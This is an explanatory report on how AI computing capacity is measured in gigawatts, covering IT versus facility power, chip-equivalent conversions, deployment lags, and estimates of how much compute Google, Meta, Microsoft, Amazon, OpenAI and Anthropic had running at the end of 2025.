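# How fast one technology company can build gigawatts of AI computing capacity

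## What a gigawatt of AI compute measures

Artificial intelligence models run on specialised computer chips, which companies install by the hundred thousand in data centres, large buildings that power and cool them. The chips train new models and run finished ones, for example when someone asks a chatbot a question. The industry calls the capacity to do this work "compute". AI companies now usually state their compute in gigawatts (GW), or billions of watts, a unit of electrical power that measures computing only indirectly. The same site can be rated at 0.8 GW or 1.2 GW depending on which equipment the figure covers, and a gigawatt of one current chip has 60% more computing capacity than a gigawatt of another. Anyone estimating how fast a company can add gigawatts must therefore first decide which equipment to count and which chips to assume.

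About a dozen names recur in this report. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta are hyperscalers, companies that run very large data centres for themselves and for cloud customers. Oracle, an established database company, now builds AI data centres on a similar scale, and CoreWeave is a younger cloud company that specialises in AI chips. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are frontier labs, companies that develop the most capable models. Both rent virtually all their compute from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs are frontier labs inside larger companies and mostly use their parents' chips. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, also mostly uses the chips of its parent, SpaceX, which owns the two Colossus sites near Memphis, Tennessee. Nvidia designs most AI chips, but Google and Amazon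 have their own, the TPU and Trainium. Much of the public evidence on these companies comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates the power of individual sites from satellite images, permits and company statements.

### Power, energy and the choice of unit

A watt is a rate of electricity use, and a watt-hour is the amount used in one hour at a rate of one watt. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, estimates that an average American household uses around 29,000 watt-hours a day. That averages about 1,200 watts, so one gigawatt (GW) would supply about 830,000 households. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gives a rounder figure of a million homes. Seattle uses about 9 million megawatt-hours a year, which Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* converts to an average of 1 GW. San Diego averages about 0.8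 GW, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*.

These comparisons overstate a data centre's electricity use because they set its maximum against a city's average. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre's average consumption is typically 60 to 80% of that maximum, because of idle time and maintenance. A 1 GW site therefore uses between 5.3 and 7 million megawatt-hours a year, well below Seattle's consumption. Comparing maximums is fairer. New York City needs about 11 GW in its busiest hour of the year, and the 99 AI data centres that Epoch AI covered at the end of November 2026 could together draw up to 20.4 GW.

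Companies measure AI computing capacity in gigawatts partly because the electricity supply determines where a large site can go. Epoch AI expects American AI data centres to need up to 30 gigawatts by late 2027, which is about 5% of US generation but would be about 90% of Britain's. AI chips are also packed so tightly that a cabinet of 72 recent Nvidia chips, a little over two metres tall, uses more than 100 kilowatts, around ten times as much as a cabinet in an ordinary data centre. The builder has to size the substation and the cooling to match, and that equipment then limits what the site can run, whichever chips the owner installs. A chip count becomes outdated sooner, since each new generation does more work per chip. Financial estimates now use gigawatts too. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) quotes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, pricing a gigawatt of AI infrastructure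 at about $50 billion.

### IT power and facility power

One Blackwell chip in Nvidia's GB200 system draws about 1,200 watts at full load. Including its share of the rest of the server, such as ordinary processors, memory and networking, brings the figure to about 1,830 watts. Switches and management computers elsewhere in the hall add another 14%, for a total of about 2,090 watts. All of this is IT power, the peak electrical power that a data centre's computing equipment can draw.

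Cooling, lighting and losses in power conversion bring the same chip's share of facility power, the peak power of the whole site, to about 2,930 watts. Epoch AI multiplies the overheads for the server (1.53), the other IT equipment (1.14) and the building (1.4) to get 2.44, so only about 41% of a site's peak power goes to the AI chips.

The last of those factors, peak power usage effectiveness (PUE), is facility power divided by IT power when the site is running at full capacity. Epoch AI's *Methodology* assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 at hyperscalers' sites and 1.4 at other sites, unless evidence about a particular site suggests otherwise. Ordinary PUE, which companies publish more often, is the same ratio for energy used over a period such as a year. It tends to be lower because cooling uses the most power on hot summer afternoons, and the average also includes cooler times. Google reported an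 average of 1.09 for 2025, but applying that number to a peak load would understate the electricity supply that a site needs.

At these ratios, 1 GW of facility power leaves between 714 and 833 MW for computing, so whether a large site reaches a gigawatt can depend on which measure is used. The OpenAI site at Abilene, Texas, part of the company's Stargate building programme, has eight buildings. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* puts the IT power of each building at 103 MW, or 824 MW in all, which is well short of a gigawatt. The facility power of the same eight buildings is about 1.2 GW.

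Companies seldom say whether they mean facility power or IT power, and the confusion can last for weeks. On 17 April 2026, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) put Abilene's operating capacity at 0.6 GW. Five days later Oracle, which owns the chips there, posted that 200 MW was operational. Part of the gap was an error, because Epoch AI had counted four buildings as running when only two were. Epoch AI corrected this in its *Changelog* the same day, which lowered the estimate to about 300 MW. The remaining difference arose because Epoch AI's 300 MW was facility power and Oracle's 200 MW was IT power. At another Stargate site, in Shackelford County, Texas, the developer Vantage reports 1.4 GW of IT power. Epoch AI lists the site at 2 GW of facility power, on the grounds that Texan summers are hot and that the planned closed-loop cooling saves water but uses more electricity.

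Epoch AI has also changed its headline measure. In November 2025 it tracked facility power and forecast which sites would pass 1 GW. A year later it ranked sites by IT power, and a site with 1 GW of IT power has 1.2 to 1.4 GW of facility power. Comparing the 2025 forecasts with the later rankings therefore overstates how many forecasts failed.

### How many chips fit in a gigawatt

Chips differ so much in speed that counting them is a poor measure of computing capacity, so Epoch AI converts them to H100-equivalents, or H100e. One H100e is 1,979 trillion operations a second, the peak speed of Nvidia's H100 at arithmetic on 8-bit numbers. The H100 is from the generation before Blackwell. As far as Epoch AI can tell, most frontier training runs use 8-bit arithmetic.

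The number of chips is a billion watts divided by the IT power per chip. Multiplying that number by each chip's rating gives the computing capacity. Epoch AI's values give the following results for 1 GW of IT power.

| Chip | IT power per chip | H100e per chip | Chips in 1 GW | H100e in 1 GW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1,453 W | 1.00 | 688,000 | 0.69 million |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 871 W | 0.66 | 1.15 million | 0.75 million |
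| Nvidia GB200 | 2,090 W | 2.53 | 478,000 | 1.21 million |

The GB200 gigawatt would fill about 6,600 of the 72-chip cabinets. It has well under half as many chips as the Trainium2 gigawatt but 60% more computing capacity. If the gigawatt is facility power, both sites have fewer chips and less capacity. At a peak PUE of 1.4, the GB200 site holds 342,000 chips, with a capacity of 0.86 million H100e.

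Nvidia sells the GB200 as a "superchip" containing two Blackwell chips, and the figures above are for one of the two. In Epoch AI's experience, industry sources that mention 50,000 GB200s usually mean 50,000 single chips, so counting them as superchips would double the number of chips at the site. Nvidia's data sheets also tend to quote speeds that assume sparsity, a shortcut that skips some of the arithmetic, and these are twice the speed available for most work. The power figures are uncertain too. Epoch AI adds 14% for switches and other shared equipment, but the share could plausibly be anything from zero to 35%, which would put between about 400,000 and 550,000 GB200 chips in a gigawatt. Amazon has not published official specifications for Trainium2's power use.

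H100e also measures only a chip's theoretical peak performance in one number format. It leaves out how quickly memory supplies data to the chip and how long the chip sits idle. Running a finished model often uses a smaller number format than training does, and the ratios between chips may differ for that work. H100e is still a much better way to compare the size of two fleets than counting chips or watts.

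Each watt supports more computing every year. Epoch AI expects the 1.4 GW of IT power at Shackelford County to support about 3.6 million H100e by late 2028, or 2.6 million per gigawatt, more than double the figure for a GB200 site. In Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the single-site record for power has doubled every ten months and the record for computing capacity every seven, which amounts to roughly 40% more computing per watt each year. A company that adds a gigawatt in 2028 will therefore get far more computing than one that added a gigawatt in 2025, but a target stated in gigawatts doesn't show this difference.

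Amazon's campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, and the Abilene site are two of the largest in the world. In November 2026, New Carlisle had 1,037 MW of IT power and 818,000 H100e, according to Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*. Abilene had 824 MW and 1,019,000 H100e. New Carlisle had 26% more power but 20% less computing capacity because Amazon filled it mainly with Trainium2 chips, while Oracle filled Abilene with Nvidia's Blackwell generation.

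The 26% gap is smaller than the uncertainty in Epoch AI's IT power estimates, which it reckons are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80% of the time. The last two buildings at each site also count as operational only by inference from how long the earlier ones took. But the reversal holds without those buildings. New Carlisle's first sixteen had 910 MW and 686,000 H100e, against 618 MW and 764,000 H100e for Abilene's first six. The Abilene figures are well supported, since the developer, Crusoe, disclosed 50,000 Blackwell chips per building and Oracle's total matches 103 MW for each. New Carlisle's last two buildings add about 1,040 H100e per megawatt, where Trainium2 would give 754. That is close to the rate Epoch AI uses for Trainium3, the successor chip, in the buildings planned for 2028, so the site's overall figure may already assume some newer hardware.

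New Carlisle led on power only briefly. SpaceX's Colossus 2 already had more computing capacity than either site, at 1,112,000 H100e by Epoch AI's estimate. By the end of the month, Epoch AI had raised its figures for Colossus 2 to 1,246 MW and 1,475,000 H100e, which put it first in both power and computing capacity.

### From announcement to operation

A gigawatt of capacity announced in a press release may be years away from being used to run AI models. Capacity passes through roughly five stages, and companies quote figures from all of them.

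Announced capacity is the least certain measure. When Amazon opened New Carlisle in October 2025, Converge Digest's *AWS Activates Project Rainier Data Center Campus* (2025) reported that the full site would have 30 buildings and up to 2.2 GW. Seven buildings were running, with about 0.4 GW of IT power in total. Capacity announced for one company may also be built for another. OpenAI had planned to expand Abilene to 2.1 GW, then decided to put the extra capacity elsewhere, and Microsoft took on a 900 MW project with Crusoe on the adjacent land.

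Contracted capacity is power that a company has signed for, often before there is a building to use it. In November 2025, CoreWeave told investors that it had about 590 MW of active power and 2.9 GW under contract, about five times as much (CoreWeave, 2025). The Energy Mag reported that by mid-2026 the company had 1.5 GW active and about 3.7 GW contracted. Its active power was about two and a half times what it had been nine months earlier, but still only about two-fifths of its contracted capacity.

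Construction milestones can also be mistaken for completion. When Crusoe announced that it had "topped off" Abilene's eighth building, The Information pointed out that only the structural frame was up and the chips had yet to be installed. The article gave mid-2026 as the expected date for the full 1.2 GW. Epoch AI estimates that the last two buildings began operating around the start of November.

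A powered site has a working electricity supply but may have nothing that uses it yet. On 1 December 2026, the infrastructure company Hut 8 leased out a site with a live grid connection of about 200 MW. The data centre that will use this power is due in the second quarter of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Hut 8 Launches 200 MW AI Data Center Build-Out*.

Capacity can do computing only at the last stage, operational capacity, when the chips are in place, powered and usable. "Delivered" can mean that a building has reached this stage or only that the building itself is finished. In September 2026 Constellation Research quoted Oracle as saying that six of Abilene's eight buildings, 618 MW, "have now been delivered to the customer". Because Oracle supplies the chips, Epoch AI takes this to mean that OpenAI can use them. Vantage's delivery date for its first building at Shackelford County is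 the day the tenant receives a finished building, and Epoch AI allows about six more months for installation and testing.

The deployment lag is the time between the sale of a chip and its first use in a data centre. Chip makers such as Nvidia record a sale once they have delivered the hardware, which may be to a firm that assembles servers. The chips may then spend weeks in storage or transit before anyone installs them. Epoch AI assumes a lag of half a quarter to two quarters, with about one quarter as the middle value, and acknowledges that there is little detailed evidence. The available evidence fits that range. CoreWeave once disclosed an installation time of about three months, and by late 2025 had cut it to weeks. At Abilene, Oracle began delivering Nvidia racks in June 2025, and the first building was fully running by late September. In worse cases, many early GB200 systems sat unused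 for months in the first half of 2025 because the racks overheated.

A one-quarter lag has a large effect in a fleet that grows this fast, because so many of the chips are recent purchases. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 only about 69% of the computing capacity Google owned was running, and about 74% of Meta's. The gap between owned and running capacity is limited because buyers may stockpile chips for a while to secure supply, but they will not keep paying for hardware they cannot plug in. A year of strong chip sales is therefore fair evidence that most of the previous year's chips were installed.

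### Campus and fleet, owner and user

A campus is one or more neighbouring data centre buildings with a shared owner or operator, counted as a single site. Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that the buildings should be within 10 kilometres of one another; they need not share a network. A fleet is all the computing capacity that one company owns or uses, across every site. OpenAI disclosed a fleet of about 1.9 GW for the end of 2025. Abilene, its best-known campus, then had two working buildings with 206 MW of IT power, about a ninth of the total. Slow growth at a famous campus is therefore weak evidence of how fast the company is adding capacity, because it may be building at many other sites.

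A company's fleet figure also depends on whether it counts the capacity the company owns or the capacity it can use. At Abilene, Crusoe built the campus, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. At New Carlisle, Amazon owns the chips and Anthropic uses them, so the same 1,037 MW belongs in Amazon's fleet under the first definition and in Anthropic's under the second. Adding the two companies' totals would count it twice.

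Owners also sometimes rent their chips to other labs. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 from SpaceX, whose own lab competes with Anthropic. Google also rents some of its chips to Anthropic, and has signed a deal to rent 110,000 chips from SpaceX starting in October 2026. Although Google probably owns more AI compute than any other firm, the amount it owns differs from the amount its own researchers and products can use.

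## How much of a technology company's infrastructure is used for AI

Frontier AI uses a minority of the computing capacity at the largest technology companies. Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind used about a third of the AI computing capacity that Google owned at the end of 2025. Google's data centres also run a lot of non-AI equipment.

Subtracting ordinary cloud computing and storage from a company's total data centre capacity leaves the capacity that holds AI chips. The frontier lab can use what remains after also subtracting chips that the company has bought but not yet put into operation, chips that customers rent, and chips that select advertisements or recommend posts and videos. No company publishes every figure in this calculation, so the estimates combine a few disclosures with a good deal of guesswork.

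### Ordinary computing and AI chips

Microsoft has about 12 GW of data centre capacity and uses about 2 GW of it for AI chips. Bloomberg reported both figures on 10 September 2026, citing people familiar with the company's plans, and Li Dan relayed them in *算力短缺倒逼AI基建扩张，微软拟将数据中心容量提高两倍至38GW*. The 12 GW covers data centres that Microsoft owns or leases, but not the computing it rents from younger cloud companies such as CoreWeave. The other 10 GW or so is for general computing, such as customers' databases, websites and files, which runs mainly on ordinary processors (CPUs).

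Microsoft is still adding general capacity, including a group of data centres near Atlanta that should gain about 300 MW this year and eventually pass 1 GW, mostly for CPUs from Intel and other makers. This is partly because AI agents need ordinary processors to search files or run software. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told investors in July that CPUs matter as much as AI chips for running agents. The company plans to have 38 GW of data centre capacity by 2032. About a third of that, or 12 to 13 GW, would be for AI chips, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *消息称微软计划用时6年将数据中心容量提升超200%* (2026), which adds that the plan could change with technology and customers' preferences.

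The 2 GW figure looks low compared with other evidence. Epoch AI estimates that Microsoft accounted for about a fifth of Nvidia's data centre revenue in 2024 and 2025, and that Nvidia had sold more than 13 million H100e by the end of 2025. A fifth of those chips would be 2.6 million H100e, which would use roughly 2.7 GW of IT power at the average efficiency of Nvidia's chips at the time. Even if a quarter of them were not yet installed, Microsoft would have been running about 2 GW of AI chips nine months before Bloomberg's report, and it has grown quickly since.

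One possible explanation is that Bloomberg's sources counted only the AI chips' own power draw. A GB200 system uses 2,090 watts of IT power per chip, of which the chip itself draws about 1,200, so 2 GW of chips would need about 3.5 GW of IT power. If the 12 GW is also IT power, AI's share of the total would be nearly 30% instead of 17%. Outsiders can't settle the question because Microsoft does not disclose how many AI chips it owns or operates (eWeek, *Microsoft AI Power Bottleneck Raises Risks for Azure Growth*).

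### Google: from chips owned to chips that DeepMind uses

Epoch AI avoids this problem for Google by starting from chip purchases instead of data centre capacity. Its model, published in September 2026, gives Google 4.98 million H100e of AI chips at the end of 2025. About three-quarters of that was Google's own TPUs, at 3.73 million H100e, and Nvidia chips made up the rest, at 1.23 million. (The parts do not quite add up to the total because each is the middle value of many simulated outcomes.)

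The figures are based mainly on the chip sellers' accounts. Epoch AI uses the revenue reported by Broadcom, which supplies TPUs to Google, to estimate how many it delivered. Nvidia says that its four or five largest customers bring in about half of its data centre revenue, but not how much each of them buys. Epoch AI therefore divides the total using estimates by Bloomberg's analysts and the research firm Omdia, which put Google's share at about 8% in 2024. It raises that to about 9% for 2025, partly because Nvidia's statements implied that its largest cloud customers were buying a bigger share than the analysts had assumed. Given these uncertainties, the estimate for all of Google's AI chips ranges from 4.25 to 5.85 million H100e. This range and those below are 90% intervals.

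Google had not yet put all of these chips to work. Epoch AI cannot observe how many were running, so it uses the number Google owned one deployment lag earlier as an estimate. Its middle estimate is 69% of the total, or 3.42 million H100e, with a plausible range of 55% to 88%. Epoch AI's earlier *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) assumed a lag of one quarter and estimated about 4 million.

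Delays also differ between companies and change over time. Nadella has said Microsoft might have chips in stock that it could not plug in, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft CEO says the company doesn't have enough electricity to install all the AI GPUs in its inventory*. By July 2026, Microsoft (2026) said it had cut the time from delivery to use by nearly half in its largest regions over the previous year. If Google has made similar progress, a larger share of its chips is running now than at the end of 2025.

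DeepMind used about 46% of the running chips. To reach this figure, Epoch AI divides Google's AI computing into the part that serves Google Cloud, which sells computing and AI services to other businesses, and the part that serves Google itself. It then estimates DeepMind's share of each, counting both the lab's research and the running of its Gemini models:

(0.50 × 0.35) + (0.50 × 0.57) = 0.46

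The two values of 0.50 come from Google. Its finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, said that about half of the company's machine-learning compute went to Cloud in 2025 and that just over half would in 2026. She did not specify whether she was measuring electrical power, money or computing capacity. Half of the spending would not be half of the capacity, because TPUs cost Google much less than Nvidia chips for the same computing.

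The 35% is DeepMind's estimated share of the Cloud half, with a range of 20% to 61%, and is largely a guess. When a business pays to use Gemini, the chips that answer its requests count as Cloud's, even though the model is DeepMind's. The rest of Cloud's AI chips go to outside customers such as Anthropic or run other developers' models. Cloud had between 1.6 million and 2 million H100e. Epoch AI reasons that Google sells less AI to businesses than OpenAI or Anthropic does, and that Anthropic probably used less than 1 million H100e to serve all its customers. Gemini's business users therefore probably needed less than half of Cloud's chips.

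Epoch AI has more evidence for the 57% figure, DeepMind's share of the computing that Google keeps for itself, but most of it is indirect. Google's parent company, Alphabet, spent $16.76 billion in 2025 on an accounting category it describes as mainly shared AI research and development. OpenAI spent $19 billion on research and development that year, including the use of roughly 900,000 H100e. DeepMind pays less for computing because it uses Google's own chips without paying a cloud company's profit margin. So a similar budget could have paid for about a million H100e of research computing, around half of what Google kept for itself. Adding the chips that run Gemini for consumers would take DeepMind's share above half. But the accounting category also includes legal costs and philanthropy, and Alphabet doesn't disclose how much of it goes to salaries.

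Google also uses AI chips for many other purposes, including search, advertising, maps, translation and self-driving cars. Its advertising business is about as large as Meta's, and Meta devotes a large share of its AI chips to choosing posts and advertisements. These other uses limit how large DeepMind's share could plausibly be. The research firm SemiAnalysis has estimated that DeepMind's training alone takes about 40% of all Google's computing. Epoch AI finds this hard to reconcile with Ashkenazi's statement, because adding the chips that run Gemini for consumers would leave almost nothing for Google's other products. Epoch AI estimates that DeepMind's share of the internal half is between 40% and 81%.

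Multiplying Google's 3.42 million H100e by DeepMind's 46% share gives 1.58 million H100e for DeepMind, with a range of 1.01 to 2.55 million. Most of the uncertainty comes from DeepMind's share, where the top of the range is more than twice the bottom, compared with 1.4 times for the number of chips Google owns. Better data on chip sales would therefore narrow the estimate only slightly, but a disclosure by Google about DeepMind's share could narrow it a great deal.

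DeepMind had about 1.6 GW of IT power (range roughly 1.0 to 2.6 GW), or about 1.9 GW of facility power at a peak PUE of 1.2. Epoch AI estimates that Google's TPUs deliver about 1,009 H100e per megawatt and that a typical mix of Nvidia chips at the end of 2025 delivers about 945, so a million H100e needed about a gigawatt. By the same conversion, Google owned about 5 GW of AI chips and was running about 3.4 GW.

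At the end of 2024, Google's running AI chips amounted to about 0.96 million H100e. The increase during 2025 was equivalent to 2 GW of IT power across all its sites if Google's older chips were about as efficient as Nvidia's H100, or 2.5 GW if they were as efficient as the fleet at the end of 2025. DeepMind's own increase is harder to estimate, because Google did not disclose how it divided its chips in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that DeepMind had 420,000 H100e at the end of that year, but calls the share of Google's chips it used for this estimate "a fairly unprincipled guess".

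Google's lead in chip ownership therefore gives DeepMind less of an advantage than it might appear to. OpenAI, which rents nearly all its chips, had 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). That is slightly more than the middle estimate for DeepMind, but the ranges overlap so much that either lab could have had more.

### Meta

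Meta has no large cloud business, so its AI chips mainly serve either its frontier lab, Meta Superintelligence Labs, or the systems that choose posts and advertisements for Facebook and Instagram. Epoch AI estimates that Meta owned 2.31 million H100e at the end of 2025, about four-fifths in Nvidia chips and the rest in AMD chips. The estimate excludes Meta's own chip, the MTIA, because Meta made relatively few in 2025. About 74% of the total, or 1.72 million H100e, was running, and the lab used about 52% of that.

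This 52% has less support than any other figure in the two estimates. Early in 2025 Meta said that most of that year's capital spending would go to its core business and not to generative AI. Epoch AI shows that the lab could still have had more than half of the AI chips, because core business spending includes spending unrelated to AI. If Meta spent 51% of its budget on the core business and 70% on AI, the 30% unrelated to AI would all count as core business, so only 21% of the budget would go to AI for recommendations and advertisements. That is less than a third of the AI spending, and the lab could have had the rest. However, Meta said only that the core business would get most of the money, and its share could have been much more than 51%.

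Outside estimates cluster around half. In mid-2025, analysts on a podcast estimated that the recommendation systems used 50 to 60% of Meta's AI chips, and SemiAnalysis estimated that about half of the chips Meta added that year went to the lab. Meta also began a costly campaign to recruit AI researchers in 2025, promising "industry-leading levels of compute", so the lab's share was probably rising. Epoch AI gives a range of 33 to 81% and calls its own estimate "vibe-sy".

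The calculation for Meta must also include chips it had begun to rent from other companies. By the end of 2025 Meta had reported deals with CoreWeave, Google, Oracle and Nebius worth some $7 billion to $8 billion a year, but little of this capacity seems to have been running yet. CoreWeave took in about $2 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and only two customers, almost certainly Microsoft and OpenAI, each accounted for more than 10% of that. Meta was therefore paying CoreWeave at most $200 million a quarter, about a third of the full rate under its contract. Epoch AI adds 91,000 H100e for all Meta's rented chips, though it gives a one-in-four chance that there were none, and assigns them to the lab.

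The total for Meta Superintelligence Labs is about 1 million H100e, with a range of 0.61 to 1.64 million. The table shows both calculations. The gigawatt figures are for IT power and assume that Meta's AMD chips are about as efficient as its Nvidia ones.

| End of 2025 | Google | Meta | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips owned | 4.98 million H100e (5.0 GW) | 2.31 million H100e (2.4 GW) | Chip sellers' revenue, divided among buyers with analysts' estimates |
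| Running | 3.42 million H100e (3.4 GW) | 1.72 million H100e (1.8 GW) | Assumed delay between sale and use |
| Lab's share of running chips | 46% | 52% | Google: one disclosure and two guesses. Meta: a guess |
| Chips rented for the lab | None included | 0.09 million H100e | Reported deals and CoreWeave's accounts |
| Used by the lab | 1.58 million H100e (1.6 GW) | 1.00 million H100e (1.1 GW) | Product of the rows above, plus any rented chips |

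### What company-wide totals imply about AI

Microsoft often tells investors how much capacity it has added. *Microsoft plans to double its data centre footprint in 2 years* reported that it added more than 2 GW in the year to June 2025. The company announced in January 2026 that it had added nearly 1 GW in one quarter, and in July that it had added another gigawatt in the quarter just ended.

These additions are consistent with Bloomberg's total of 12 GW. DatacenterDynamics' *Microsoft to double new data center capacity this year* described leaked documents that put Microsoft's IT capacity above 5 GW in early 2024. Adding 2 GW in the year to June 2025 and about 1 GW a quarter over the following year would bring the total to at least 11 GW.

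Much less than half of the new capacity may have been for AI. In October 2025 Nadella said that Microsoft would increase its AI capacity by 80% in the year to June 2026 and nearly double its total data centre footprint over two years, according to Directions on Microsoft (2025), a research firm that follows the company. Doubling in two years means growing by about 41% a year, so AI capacity was due to grow about twice as fast as the total, but from a much smaller base. If Microsoft met its plan and reached 2 GW of AI capacity, about 0.9 GW of the roughly 4 GW it added was for AI. If AI capacity was really 3.5 GW, the increase was about 1.6 GW.

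Capital spending is also a poor guide to how much of a company's infrastructure is used for AI. Microsoft spent $41 billion in the quarter to June 2026, about two-thirds of it on equipment with a short working life, mainly CPUs and AI chips, but did not report the two separately. Epoch AI notes that Amazon has the highest capital spending of any hyperscaler, but that a large minority of it goes to warehouses and other retail infrastructure. Google spent about $90 billion in 2025, of which only $12 billion to $13 billion went to TPU chips, although the data centres that house them cost several times as much.

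A chip count is more informative. Amazon disclosed that it had deployed 1.4 million of its Trainium2 chips by early 2026, which Epoch AI converts to about 1.2 GW of IT power. That is a minimum for Amazon's AI capacity, since the company also buys Nvidia chips. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon accounts for 8 to 9% of Nvidia's data centre revenue, which would imply a little over 1 GW of Nvidia chips by the end of 2025. Amazon's AI chips would then have needed more than 2 GW, including any not yet installed. Much of this capacity served customers, especially Anthropic, so the total is a poor guide to how much computing Amazon's own AI researchers had.

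Where's Your Ed At's *Where Are All The Data Centers* objects that hyperscalers disclose neither how many data centres they have built nor how much capacity is available, despite more than $800 billion of capital spending by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft in three years. Microsoft does report how many new data centres it has, 88 in the year to June 2026, and announces capacity in gigawatts for some quarters. But the complaint is largely fair about AI. The only figure for AI's share of Microsoft's capacity comes from unnamed people, and Ashkenazi described how Google's AI computing is divided without giving the total.

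Some of the gigawatt figures in company reports measure electricity generation rather than computing capacity. Microsoft had contracted 34 GW of renewable energy worldwide by its 2024 financial year, according to Data Centre Magazine (2026). This is the maximum output of wind farms, solar farms and other generators, and it is nearly three times the company's data centre capacity. Wind and solar farms usually produce much less than their maximum, and many of the generators may supply grids far from any of Microsoft's data centres.

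### Annual electricity use

Technology companies also report their annual electricity use, which measures actual consumption instead of plans. But estimating AI capacity from these figures requires an assumption at every step, and together the assumptions leave a very wide range of estimates.

A company that reports using 30 million megawatt-hours in its data centres in a year consumed an average of 3.4 GW over the year's 8,760 hours. If that average was 60 to 80% of the maximum, as at a typical AI data centre, the sites had between 4.3 and 5.7 GW of facility power. At a peak PUE of 1.2, they had between 3.6 and 4.8 GW of IT power. If AI chips accounted for a sixth of this, as in Bloomberg's figures for Microsoft, the company had 0.6 to 0.8 GW for AI. If they accounted for half, it had 1.8 to 2.4 GW. The same electricity use could therefore correspond to AI capacities that differ by a factor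 of four. This range doesn't account for ordinary data centres that run closer to their maximum, or further below it, than AI data centres do.

A company's electricity use for a year also understates the year-end size of a fast-growing fleet, because it reflects the average fleet during the year. Google's running AI chips grew from 0.96 million to 3.42 million H100e during 2025. If they grew at a steady percentage rate, the average over the year was about 1.9 million, or 57% of the final figure. The gap is smaller in watts, because newer chips do more computing per watt, but it is still large. It widens further as the company keeps building during the several months before it publishes the total.

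The electricity a company reports also may not match the computing it uses. When Microsoft rents computing from CoreWeave, the power is used at CoreWeave's sites, and Microsoft may not count it as its own consumption. When Google rents chips to Anthropic, Google's total includes the electricity, although Anthropic uses the computing. A company's electricity use can therefore rise because it has more customers, and a frontier lab can gain a great deal of computing without any change in its parent company's consumption.

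Electricity figures still give an upper limit on the power used by AI chips. If a company's data centres drew an average of 3.4 GW over a year, the AI chips at those sites can't have drawn more than that on average. If its consumption rose by 1 GW from one year to the next, it is unlikely to have added several gigawatts of busy AI chips early in the second year, unless other equipment used much less power than before or the chips were at someone else's sites.

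### Where frontier AI ends

Any estimate of a lab's share depends on separating frontier AI from other AI, but the two overlap. Instagram chooses what appears in a feed using large transformers, the same kind of neural network that chatbots use. Google puts AI-written summaries at the top of many search results. Epoch AI counts the chips that generate these summaries as DeepMind's because the models are DeepMind's, but the summaries are also part of Google's ordinary search business. Epoch AI acknowledges that it has no general definition of a frontier use and does not know how much of DeepMind's research supports products such as advertising.

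Epoch AI says its ranges are already wide enough to cover the problem. For Google, the arithmetic supports this. If every AI chip that Google kept for itself counted as frontier AI, including those for advertising and maps, the share would rise from 46% to about 68%. DeepMind's total would then be 2.3 million H100e, still within the published range. A much stricter definition, counting only 40% of the internal chips and 20% of Cloud's, would lower the total to about 1 million, close to the bottom of the range.

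The answer fits Meta less well. Counting its recommendation systems as frontier AI would raise the total from 1 million to about 1.8 million H100e, above the top of Epoch AI's range. A narrower definition would lower the estimate, because Epoch AI counts all of Meta Superintelligence Labs, including basic research, and not just the team that builds the largest language models. Comparisons between Meta and OpenAI or Anthropic therefore depend on the definition used.

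The definition matters much less for judging how fast a company can build. A rack of AI chips needs the same power connection, cooling and installation work whether it trains a chatbot or ranks advertisements, and a company can switch its own chips between these uses without building anything. So the best measure here is the company's whole running AI fleet, which was about 3.4 GW of IT power at Google and 1.8 GW at Meta at the end of 2025.

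## How AI developers that rent their computing count it

At the end of 2025, OpenAI had about 1.9 GW of AI capacity running, close to Meta's 1.8 GW, but owned almost none of it. Anthropic probably had about 1.4 GW, also almost all rented. OpenAI and Anthropic count the capacity they can use, while the companies they rent from count the same chips as their own.

### Gigawatts without data centres

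A developer that rents signs a contract with a cloud company such as Microsoft or Oracle, typically for about five years. The cloud company buys the chips, installs them in a building that it owns or leases, and charges for their use. The developer therefore reports a large compute expense and very little property. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026 but only $482 million on property and equipment, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). At the $50 billion per gigawatt that Nvidia's chief executive has quoted, $482 million would build about 10 MW.

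OpenAI's finance chief called renting computing "partnering rather than owning" in January 2026, but OpenAI and Anthropic now both want more control. In July OpenAI said it could "own, partner, or buy" capacity, though its *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) gives no gigawatt figure. Anthropic has started a programme called Anthropic Direct, in which it leases the chips itself and other firms run the buildings. The programme's first data centre began operating in 2026.

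Developers that rent their computing are hard to find in chip sellers' accounts. Nvidia told investors that one "AI research and deployment company" had contributed a meaningful amount of Nvidia's revenue by buying cloud services from Nvidia's customers. OpenAI describes itself in those words, but Nvidia did not name the company or give an amount. Outsiders therefore have to estimate rented fleets from electrical power or cloud bills, rather than from chip purchases as they do for Google and Meta.

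### OpenAI's 1.9 GW

OpenAI had 0.2 GW of computing capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and about 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, according to *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026). It therefore added about 1.3 GW in 2025, across many sites and several cloud companies.

Friar did not say whether the 1.9 GW was IT power or facility power. Epoch AI thinks IT power is about 90% likely, because technology companies quote it more often and because reading the figure as facility power would give OpenAI just over 1 million H100e, which seems too few.

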